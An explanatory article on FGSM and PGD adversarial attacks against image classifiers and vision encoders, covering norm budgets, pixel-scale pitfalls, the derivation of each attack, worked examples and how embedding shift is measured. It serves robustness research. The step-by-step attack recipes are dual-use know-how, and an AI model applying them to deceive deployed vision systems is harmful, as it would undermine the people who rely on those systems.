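# FGSM and PGD attacks on image classifiers and how the resulting shift in embeddings is measured

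## Image classifiers, embeddings and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to a category such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, computed to make the network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard ways of computing one. Researchers usually score these attacks by how often the predicted category changes, but they can also measure how far the perturbation moves the image's embedding, the list of numbers inside the network that the network uses to compute the category.

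### From pixels to class scores

A network receives an image as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, uses this example, with a classifier that turns the 3,072 numbers into ten class scores, one per category. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which most software rescales to between 0 and 1. From here on, x stands for the image vector.

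For each class, the simplest classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Batra's lecture slides use an example picture of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with a constant of 3.2, so the dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The "ship" score is 60.75. (The slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the ship's constant of −1.2.) The classifier picks the class with the highest score, which here is "dog".

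A deep network puts many layers between the pixels and the scores. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and then applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into an embedding, meaning the vector of activations, or layer outputs, at a chosen layer. That layer is usually the last one before the class scores. The head is the part that turns the embedding into scores. In AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the present wave of work on image recognition, the embedding has 4,096 entries and the head is one linear layer that converts them into 1,000 scores. Writing h(x) for the embedding, a linear head computes

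z = W h(x) + b

where z is the list of class scores, W a table of weights and b a list of constants. This is the four-pixel sum again, with activations in place of pixels.

A head can also be built without training on labelled images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) describes how this is done for CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from pairs of images and captions. CLIP has a second encoder for text. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", embeds the phrases, and picks the class whose phrase embedding is closest in direction to the image's embedding. Changing the phrases produces a new classifier on the same image encoder.

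### The loss and its two gradients

Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. For classifiers, the loss is nearly always the cross-entropy. The softmax function first turns the network's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The loss is then L = −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is correct.

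The loss depends on the weights and the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to each. A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, and an attack uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explain that training searches for weights that make the loss small on fixed images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and searches for a change to the image that makes the loss large.

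Suppose the four-pixel classifier is given a picture of a cat. Softmax puts practically all the probability on "dog", and the loss is the gap between the dog score and the cat score, 534.7. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is the dog weights minus the cat weights, or (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0), so brightening the first three pixels and darkening the fourth increases the loss. The gradient with respect to the dog weights is the pixel values, (56, 231, 24, 2), and the gradient with respect to the cat weights is the same list with minus signs. A training step would therefore lower the dog weights and raise the cat weights. A deep network requires more arithmetic, but backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the loss backwards, yields both gradients with little extra computation.

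Computing ∇ₓL exactly requires white-box access, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) requires only that the attacker can obtain the encoder's output for any image and the derivative of that output with respect to the image. Anyone who downloads an open encoder can compute both.

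### The first adversarial perturbations

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, so the network receives x + δ. The attacker must keep δ within a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed under a stated norm (a rule for measuring a vector's size).

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the phenomenon its name. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest δ that would make the network assign it, with no preset budget, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because that problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised c times the size of δ plus the loss for the wrong label. (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) restates the method with the squared length of δ as its size.) They searched for a c small enough that the label changed but not so small that δ was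 larger than necessary. For each value they ran L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses a history of recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves, so one adversarial image took several full optimisation runs, each with many gradient computations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered this too much computation for use inside training and proposed FGSM as a replacement.

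The search was slow but succeeded on every image tried. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, and the network labelled all the perturbed images shown in the paper as ostriches. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, perturbations that changed pixels by 0.058 on average (a root mean square, again on the 0-to-1 scale) reduced a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to 0% accuracy on its training images. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The network therefore tolerated changes of that size in most directions but failed in a few, which is why an attacker needs a gradient to find them.

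Much of that paper concerned embeddings. Szegedy and colleagues took a network that had learned from about 10 million unlabeled YouTube images, trained a car detector on its last-layer activations without changing the network, and found small perturbations that made the detector miss cars. They also observed that the images picked out by a random direction in an embedding are as alike in content as those picked out by a single activation. This suggested that the information lies in the space as a whole, which is a reason to measure how far the whole vector moves rather than selected entries.

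For each layer, Szegedy and colleagues computed a constant that limits how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. The product of these constants, multiplied by the size of δ, bounds how far the embedding can move. For the seven layers of AlexNet up to the embedding, the published constants range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 198,000, not counting the network's normalisation layers. This bound is too loose to rule out much. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would guarantee that they don't. Measuring how far an embedding actually moves requires attacking the network.

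### A changed label and a moved embedding

An attack on a classifier has two outcomes that one can score. The label may change, and the embedding will almost certainly move. The change in the embedding is

Δh = h(x + δ) − h(x)

and the embedding shift is the size of that change, ‖Δh‖ if the distance is the ordinary straight-line one.

The size of an embedding shift does not determine whether the label changes. Suppose an embedding has two entries, and the head uses the first as the score for class A and the second as the score for class B. A clean image with embedding (1.00, 0.90) is assigned to class A. A perturbation that moves the embedding to (0.94, 0.96) changes the label with a shift of only about 0.08. Another that moves it to (3.00, 0.90) produces a shift of 2 but increases the classifier's confidence in class A.

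Researchers measure the shift in embeddings mainly because encoders are reused. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained an encoder without labels and then used it, without changing its weights, for tasks that include object detection and image segmentation. Such an encoder has no single label to attack, and a weakness in it may affect every system built on it. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, tested this with perturbations that use neither labels nor knowledge of the task. Perturbations that targeted only the embedding, and changed no pixel value by more than 2/255, made three vision transformers (a common type of encoder) misclassify between 96.5% and 98.1% of images. PGD with access to the labels reached at least 99.8%. Their full attack, which also disrupts the encoder's attention layers, worsened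 captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation too.

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for linear heads on a small DINOv2 encoder, a predecessor of DINOv3. An embedding attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 94% to 1%, and roughly tripled the typical error in estimated depth. An older DINO encoder, fine-tuned to resist embedding attacks, kept 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the embedding attack but only 2% under PGD on the labels.

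Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe an attacker who can read a public encoder but not the private classifier built on it. The attacker alters a picture of a cat until its embedding resembles that of a dog, and the classifier then classifies it as a dog. The encoder's publisher cannot measure this risk with labels, because the labels belong to applications that other people will build later. Existing labels can also be incomplete or misleading, and any set of them limits the measurement to one task.

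A change in the predicted label shows that an image crossed a decision boundary, but not how far its embedding moved. Measuring the embeddings can add useful information. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied everyday edits such as JPEG compression and blurring to images and measured how widely the resulting embeddings spread, which requires no labels. They found that average classification accuracy was roughly a linear function of this spread. These edits were not attacks, though, and the result of Kowalczuk and colleagues is a reason not to assume that the same relationship holds when an attacker chooses δ.

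Embedding shift is a finer measure than label change, but it is harder to interpret. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that an attack on a label clearly succeeds or fails, while no threshold defines when an embedding has moved "too far". A shift of 2 may be very large in one encoder and trivial in another.

### Distance between embeddings and distance to the eye

By 2014, computer vision researchers had taken to using the Euclidean distance between network features, or embeddings, as a measure of how different two images look. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that year that the resemblance between the two is "clearly flawed" if a change that nobody can see is enough to move an image to a different class in the network's representation.

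A changed label does not show that an embedding moved far, since an image near a decision boundary can cross it with a tiny shift. Croce and colleagues tested embedding distances directly, using a task that presents a reference image and two alternatives and asks which alternative people judge closer to the reference. Distances from a standard DINO encoder agreed with the human answer 90.2% of the time, and those from a large CLIP encoder 81.7%. They then perturbed the reference image by at most 4/255 per pixel value, aiming to reverse the answer. Agreement fell to 1.1% for DINO and to zero for CLIP, although the reference image looked much the same to a person. These encoders' distances therefore track human judgement on ordinary images but not under attack.

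The flaw comes partly from training. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the DINO encoder to keep the embeddings of perturbed images close to those of the clean originals. On clean images, the fine-tuned encoder agreed with people 90.9% of the time, slightly more often than before. Under the same attack, it still agreed with them 72.2% of the time.

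## Choosing the norm and the perturbation budget

An embedding shift means little unless the reader knows how large a change to the image produced it. An attacker therefore first chooses a norm for the perturbation δ and a budget ε. In the embedding attacks described above, Silva and colleagues used a budget of 2/255, Croce and colleagues used 4/255, and Kowalczuk and colleagues used 8/255. This difference alone means their results are not directly comparable.

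### Three norms

The perturbation δ has n entries, one for each pixel value. The common norms are

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|

L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the straight-line length of δ, and L1 is the total change. Some researchers also use L0, the number of entries that change at all. Here are two perturbations of a grey picture with three pixels:

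| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) | 0.03 | 0.052 | 0.09 |
| (0.05, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first perturbation is larger in L1, the second is larger in L∞, and the two are almost equal in L2. An L∞ budget of 0.04 permits only the first, and an L1 budget of 0.06 permits only the second. L∞ attacks therefore tend to make faint changes across the whole picture, while L1 attacks can make strong changes to a few pixels. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model may resist faint, widespread changes and still be much weaker against strong changes to a few pixels.

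### The customary budgets

Most work on image classifiers uses the L∞ norm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used two L∞ budgets that became standard, 0.3 on MNIST with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10 with pixels scaled from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. They used L∞ as a stand-in for visual similarity and called for fuller notions of similarity in later work.

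The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one because handwritten digits stay recognisable under much larger pixel changes than photographs do. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25 on MNIST, noted that almost every pixel in a digit is either ink or no ink, so people can easily read the digits through changes of that size. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people can often identify an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

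For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses this value for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10, it uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. It takes these budgets from earlier papers, on the understanding that no change within them should alter what the picture shows.

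These L∞ values are still current. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 4/255 for both training and testing on ImageNet. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also uses 4/255 on medical images, and repeating its experiments at 8/255 produced the same overall trends. L2 and L1 budgets vary more between papers. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues use 3.0 for L2 and 40 for L1, while *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) uses 2 and 75. The L2 and L1 columns below follow Scionis and colleagues.

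| Images | Pixel values (n) | L∞ budget | Largest L2 size it permits | Usual L2 budget | Usual L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 40 |

### Converting an L∞ budget to L2

The fourth column follows from the definitions. If no entry of δ exceeds ε in size, then each δᵢ² is at most ε², the sum of all n squares is at most nε², and

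‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√n

If each entry of a perturbation can change by at most ε, its L2 norm is at most √n ε, where n is the number of values in the image. The norm reaches this limit when every entry is either +ε or −ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the limit is about 1.74 at ε = 8/255. A 224 by 224 colour image from ImageNet has 150,528 values, so the limit is about 6.09 at ε = 4/255. The L1 norm is at most nε, which is about 96 for CIFAR-10 and 2,361 for ImageNet at the same values of ε.

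The customary L2 budgets are well below these maxima, but they still allow some changes that the L∞ budgets rule out, and vice versa. An attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 2.3/255, but could instead change a single value by 0.5, which an L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out. Robustness in one norm is therefore a separate claim from robustness in another. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5. Breaking it with an L∞ change below 0.1 is useful research but does not refute the claim, since such a change can have an L2 size of up to 5.5 on CIFAR-10.

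### The grey-image ceiling

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey rectangle, because every value is within 0.5 of the midpoint. No classifier can then do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Such a result can only mean that the attack was too weak to find the perturbations its budget allowed.

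The same argument applies to embeddings, and it already matters at ε below 0.5. If two images differ by no more than 2ε in every pixel value, an attacker can move each halfway towards the other and produce the same picture, which has the same embedding in any encoder. At ε = 0.5 this is true of every pair of images. L2 has a comparable limit. Carlini and colleagues report that half of MNIST digits lie within an L2 distance of 9 of some image of a different digit, so a claim of typical robustness beyond that distance must be wrong.

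### Mistakes with pixel scales

The size of a perturbation budget ε depends on the pixel scale. If a program stores images as values from 0 to 1 and receives ε = 8, the attack has no effective limit. If it stores them as values from 0 to 255 and receives ε = 8/255, the attack can change each value by only 0.03 of a grey level (one step on the 0-to-255 scale). Older papers need particular care because their budgets may be on other scales. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ε as 0.25 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.007 for ImageNet, but only the MNIST value is on the 0-to-1 scale. Preprocessing had changed the spread of values in their CIFAR-10 images, and 0.007 was the size of one grey level after their ImageNet network's conversion, compared with 0.0039 on the 0-to-1 scale.

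Normalisation causes a similar error that is harder to spot. Many networks subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, as the ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* do. The usual ImageNet standard deviations are between 0.22 and 0.23, so a change of 4/255, or 0.0157, in the original picture becomes a change of about 0.07 in the network's input. Someone who applies a budget of 0.0157 after normalisation has allowed a change of only about 0.9/255 in the original picture, less than a quarter of the intended amount. The embedding will then move less than it should, making the encoder look more robust than it is. The simplest remedy is to keep the image on the 0-to-1 scale, apply the perturbation there, and treat normalisation as the network's first layer.

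The attack must also keep every pixel value valid. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range of real pixel values. With a budget of 8 grey levels, a pixel at 250 can end up anywhere from 242 to 255. Without the second clip, the embedding would be measured on an input that no image file can store. Clipping also makes some changes smaller, so two images attacked with the same ε can receive perturbations of different L2 size.

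Attacks compute fractional changes, such as 2.6 grey levels, so it is easy to forget that an ordinary 8-bit file stores only whole levels. Anyone who wants the result to hold for real image files should round the attacked image before computing its embedding. With a budget of exactly 8/255, rounding to the nearest level cannot push a change past the limit, because the original value and the limit are both whole levels. Some papers, including *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), write the budget as 0.031. That is 7.9 grey levels, so the largest permitted whole change is 7. Rounding restricts L1 attacks much more. An L1 budget of 40 totals 10,200 grey levels, enough to change only about 7% of the values in a 224×224 image by one level each.

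The effect of an L2 or L1 budget depends on image resolution. An L2 budget of 3.0, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2/255 in a 224×224 image and by about 14/255 in a 32×32 one. To keep the average change the same, the L2 budget must grow with √n, where n is the number of values in the image. Between these two sizes, that is a factor of seven, so the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 corresponds to 3.5 at ImageNet size, fairly close to the customary 3.0. An L∞ budget limits each value separately and needs no such conversion, which is why *RobustBench* applies 4/255 to ImageNet models at every input resolution. Even so, attacks with the same ε may not be equally severe. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with weights of a given average size, the largest possible change in an activation grows in proportion to n.

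### Norms and what people notice

A norm budget is meant to keep the perturbation small to the human eye, but it does so poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which people barely notice but can be very large in any of these norms. In an extreme case, a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide looks the same after a one-pixel shift, although every pixel value has changed by the full range. Conversely, a small-norm change can remove an edge that people rely on to recognise an object.

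On MNIST, the L2 size of a perturbation does not alone determine how visible it is. An L∞ budget of 0.3 permits an L2 size of up to 8.4, yet people can often still read the digit because the change is spread evenly. Mądry and colleagues also ran attacks with an L2 budget of 4.5, which let the attacker concentrate the change on the pixels that mattered, and judged that the resulting images could confuse a person.

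Researchers have often adopted pixel norms without checking that they match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Of those, half did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest offered no justification. Based on its experiments with people, it advised against using pixel norms to define a "small change". It also advised against several alternatives, including distances between network representations.

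Even the standard budget can change what a picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and collected the 2,629 test images that fooled it. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these images. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label, and in 39% of those cases most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Three labellers from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample, but all three did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones. An encoder ought to move an image's embedding when the picture has come to look like something else, so researchers who attack a robust encoder at 8/255 should look at the images before they count a large shift as a failure.

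Lorenz and colleagues object to 8/255 on different grounds. They tested AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A simple detector that used only the images' frequency content caught every attacked image. It missed 43% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. On ImageNet, AutoAttack was easier to detect at higher resolution, with the detector missing 11% of attacked images at 32×32 pixels and 4% at 64×64. These results are good evidence that such attacks leave a statistical trace, but weaker evidence that people can see the changes, because a detector can find patterns that people cannot.

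One alternative is to set the budget in a learned measure of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images. LPIPS has the same weakness under attack as the DINO and CLIP distances described earlier. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that perturbations of at most 0.05 per pixel value can produce a large LPIPS distance, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often reverse the results of such measures. LPIPS has a further drawback as a budget for embedding attacks. It is itself a distance between embeddings, so the limit on the attack would be the same kind of quantity as the shift being measured, whereas a pixel norm does not depend on any network.

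Another option is to keep the norm as the limit and also report several measures of visibility. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) reports seven, including L2, LPIPS and SSIM, which compares local structure in the original and perturbed images. As one step-size setting increased, the paper's attack succeeded more often and its perturbations became less visible by five of the seven measures. The exceptions were L∞ and FID, which compares whole sets of images. Two attacks with the same L∞ budget can therefore differ in how visible their perturbations are.

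The case for norms is mainly practical. They are easy to compute, gradient attacks can enforce them exactly, and anyone can reproduce a budget from a single number. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based setting "highly limited" but defend it because it is well defined and a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Croce and colleagues likewise treat robustness to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. A norm budget is therefore better suited to exposing a weakness than to certifying that none exists. If two images look alike but their embeddings are far apart, the encoder has a real weakness, even if the norm is crude.

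Any single value of ε is still somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can affect how models compare. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget for 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking. All ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places when they varied the L∞ budget. They recommend plotting the result against a range of budgets, as Carlini and colleagues had before them. For embeddings, this means measuring the shift at several values of ε, including the customary one so that others can compare their results.

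## Running FGSM and PGD

After choosing a norm and a budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation of size at most ε that makes the loss largest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time. FGSM and PGD both approximate the solution. FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step, while PGD takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each.

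### Deriving FGSM

Close to the clean image, the loss is roughly a linear function of the perturbation. If gᵢ is the entry of the input gradient ∇ₓL for pixel value i, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An L∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. In one line,

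δ = ε sign(∇ₓL)

which is FGSM. To the extent that the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. The sizes of the gᵢ affect how much the loss rises, but only their signs affect the choice of δ.

In the four-pixel classifier described earlier, the cat picture had pixel values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the gradient was (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0). With a budget of 8 grey levels, FGSM gives δ = (8, 8, 8, −8), which would raise the loss by 8 × 7.1 = 56.8. But the fourth pixel can only fall from 2 to 0, so clipping changes the perturbation to (8, 8, 8, −2), and the loss rises by 44.8, from 534.7 to 579.5. This prediction is exact because the loss in this example is almost perfectly linear.

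### Why dimension matters

A linear score computed from a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights. If each weight has size 0.01 and every pixel value changes by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The two perturbations have the same size in L∞, L2 and L1, but the first has about 55 times the effect. For an image with n pixel values this ratio is √n, or about 388 for a 224×224 colour image.

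This cancellation explains why Szegedy and colleagues could add strong random noise to digits without causing errors. It also makes noise a poor substitute for an attack during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise of the same L∞ size as their attack, but FGSM still fooled these networks on 86% to 90% of test images, about as often as it fooled a network trained without noise.

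In 2014, FGSM produced strikingly high error rates for a method that needs so little computation. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final conversion into probabilities, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s. FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation for this kind of model, and it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

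### The linear explanation and its critics

From these results, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, since designers favour components that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. Earlier researchers had suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. As support, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a network's class scores changed almost linearly as they increased ε along the FGSM direction, and that the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. They also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model whose confidence falls as an image moves away from a stored template. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of images, but the model's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%.

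In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested the assumption behind this argument. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, consists of many linear pieces, and its slope changes only where one piece meets the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every piece along the straight line between two images, and applied it to lines from clean images to FGSM images that the network misclassified. If the linear explanation were literally true, each line would stay within one piece, but the lines crossed many. On ordinary MNIST networks, the FGSM lines crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as lines in random directions.

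Many small linear pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the path to the adversarial image. The average error was over 250%. This is strong evidence that a network is not close to linear between the two images. It is weaker evidence against the argument about dimension, which requires only that thousands of small contributions mostly push the same way. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient that grows several times longer without changing its signs would produce a large error in this test but leave the attack unaffected. The linear approximation seems good enough to find a harmful direction, but not to predict how much harm it does or to find the worst perturbation within the budget.

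### PGD step by step

PGD reduces its dependence on linearity by moving a short distance and then recomputing the gradient. Its name comes from the fact that raising the loss is the same as descending on the negative loss. For an L∞ budget, the procedure is:

1. Start at a random point. Draw each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and add α sign(∇ₓL) to δ, where α is the step size.
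3. Project δ back into the budget. In L∞ this means clipping each entry to between −ε and ε.
4. Clip x + δ to the valid pixel range, usually 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point, and keep the most damaging result for each image.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used a typical current configuration of 20 steps of size ε/4 with three restarts, and counted an image as robust only if it survived all three. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. Durgule also recorded the loss and the gradient direction at every step. These curves looked much the same for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. A smooth loss curve therefore suggests that the attack has run long enough, but it is little evidence of how robust the network is.

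A two-pixel picture is enough to show why the repeated gradients help. Suppose the pixels have values 100 and 150, and changing them by u and v grey levels changes the loss by

0.03u + 0.01v − 0.005uv

The last term makes the effect of each pixel depend on the other. The gradient is (0.03 − 0.005v, 0.01 − 0.005u), which at the clean image is (0.03, 0.01). With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM therefore sets (u, v) to (8, 8), and the loss changes by 0.24 + 0.08 − 0.32 = 0.

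Here are two steps of PGD with the same budget and a step size of 5:

| Stage | Gradient used | δ before projection | δ after projection | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | – | (1, −2) | 0.02 |
| Step 1 | (0.04, 0.005) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | 0.12 |
| Step 2 | (0.015, −0.02) | (11, −2) | (8, −2) | 0.30 |

The first step raises both pixels, as FGSM does. At the new point, the gradient's second entry is negative, so the attack now lowers the second pixel. Two further steps would bring the perturbation to (8, −8), where the loss has risen by 0.48, the most this budget allows.

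### The basic iterative method and other variants

PGD developed from the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The basic iterative method uses the same signed steps and clipping as PGD, but starts at the clean image and runs once. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by one grey level per step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8. They chose that number so the perturbation could reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation.

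An attack that starts from the clean image follows the same path every time, so running it again cannot improve a poor result. Random starts remove that limitation. Researchers use the names FGSM and PGD loosely, and Mądry and colleagues described repeated FGSM steps as essentially PGD. Comparing results therefore requires checking how each attack started and how many times it ran.

Both methods can also aim for a particular wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one, so the signed step becomes

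δ ← δ − α sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, target))

Kurakin and colleagues used a targeted attack because ImageNet contains many similar classes, and an untargeted attack may only change one breed of sled dog into another. They targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produced mistakes such as a dog classified as an aeroplane.

With an L2 budget, the best single step under the linear approximation points along the gradient itself, not its signs. PGD then uses

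δ ← δ + α g / ‖g‖₂

where g is the gradient at the current point. If the result is longer than ε, the projection multiplies the whole of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. Clipping the pixels afterwards can only shrink δ further, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

In the four-pixel example, the unclipped FGSM perturbation (8, 8, 8, −8) has an L2 length of 16. An L2 step of the same length is about (5.8, 8.0, 8.9, −8.9), which changes the pixel with the smallest gradient less and the two with the largest gradients more. It would raise the loss by 57.5, compared with 56.8 for FGSM. The gain is small because the four gradient entries are similar in size, and it grows when a few pixels have much larger gradients than the others.

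### Step size and number of steps

The step size α and the number of steps together determine how much of the budget the attack can explore. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Seven steps can move a pixel value by 14/255 in total, and reaching the edge of the budget from the clean value takes only four. A random start can make the distance longer. If a value starts at −8/255 and the attack pushes it toward +8/255, it only gets to +6/255 after seven steps. With a uniform random start, about one value in eight starts too far from the edge it is pushed toward to reach it.

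As a simple rule, the number of steps multiplied by α should therefore be at least 2ε, and preferably several times that, so that the attack has steps left to change direction. Durgule's 20 steps of ε/4 cover 5ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion evaluated their networks with 50 steps of ε/4 and ten restarts, which covers 12.5ε per run. This requires 500 gradient computations per image, or five million for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10,000 for FGSM.

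Very large steps also cause problems. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves each value to +ε or −ε regardless of where it was, so the attack can only jump between the corners of the permitted region. Signed steps also do not get shorter as the gradient weakens, so if the best value for a pixel lies inside the budget, the attack will repeatedly overshoot it by up to α.

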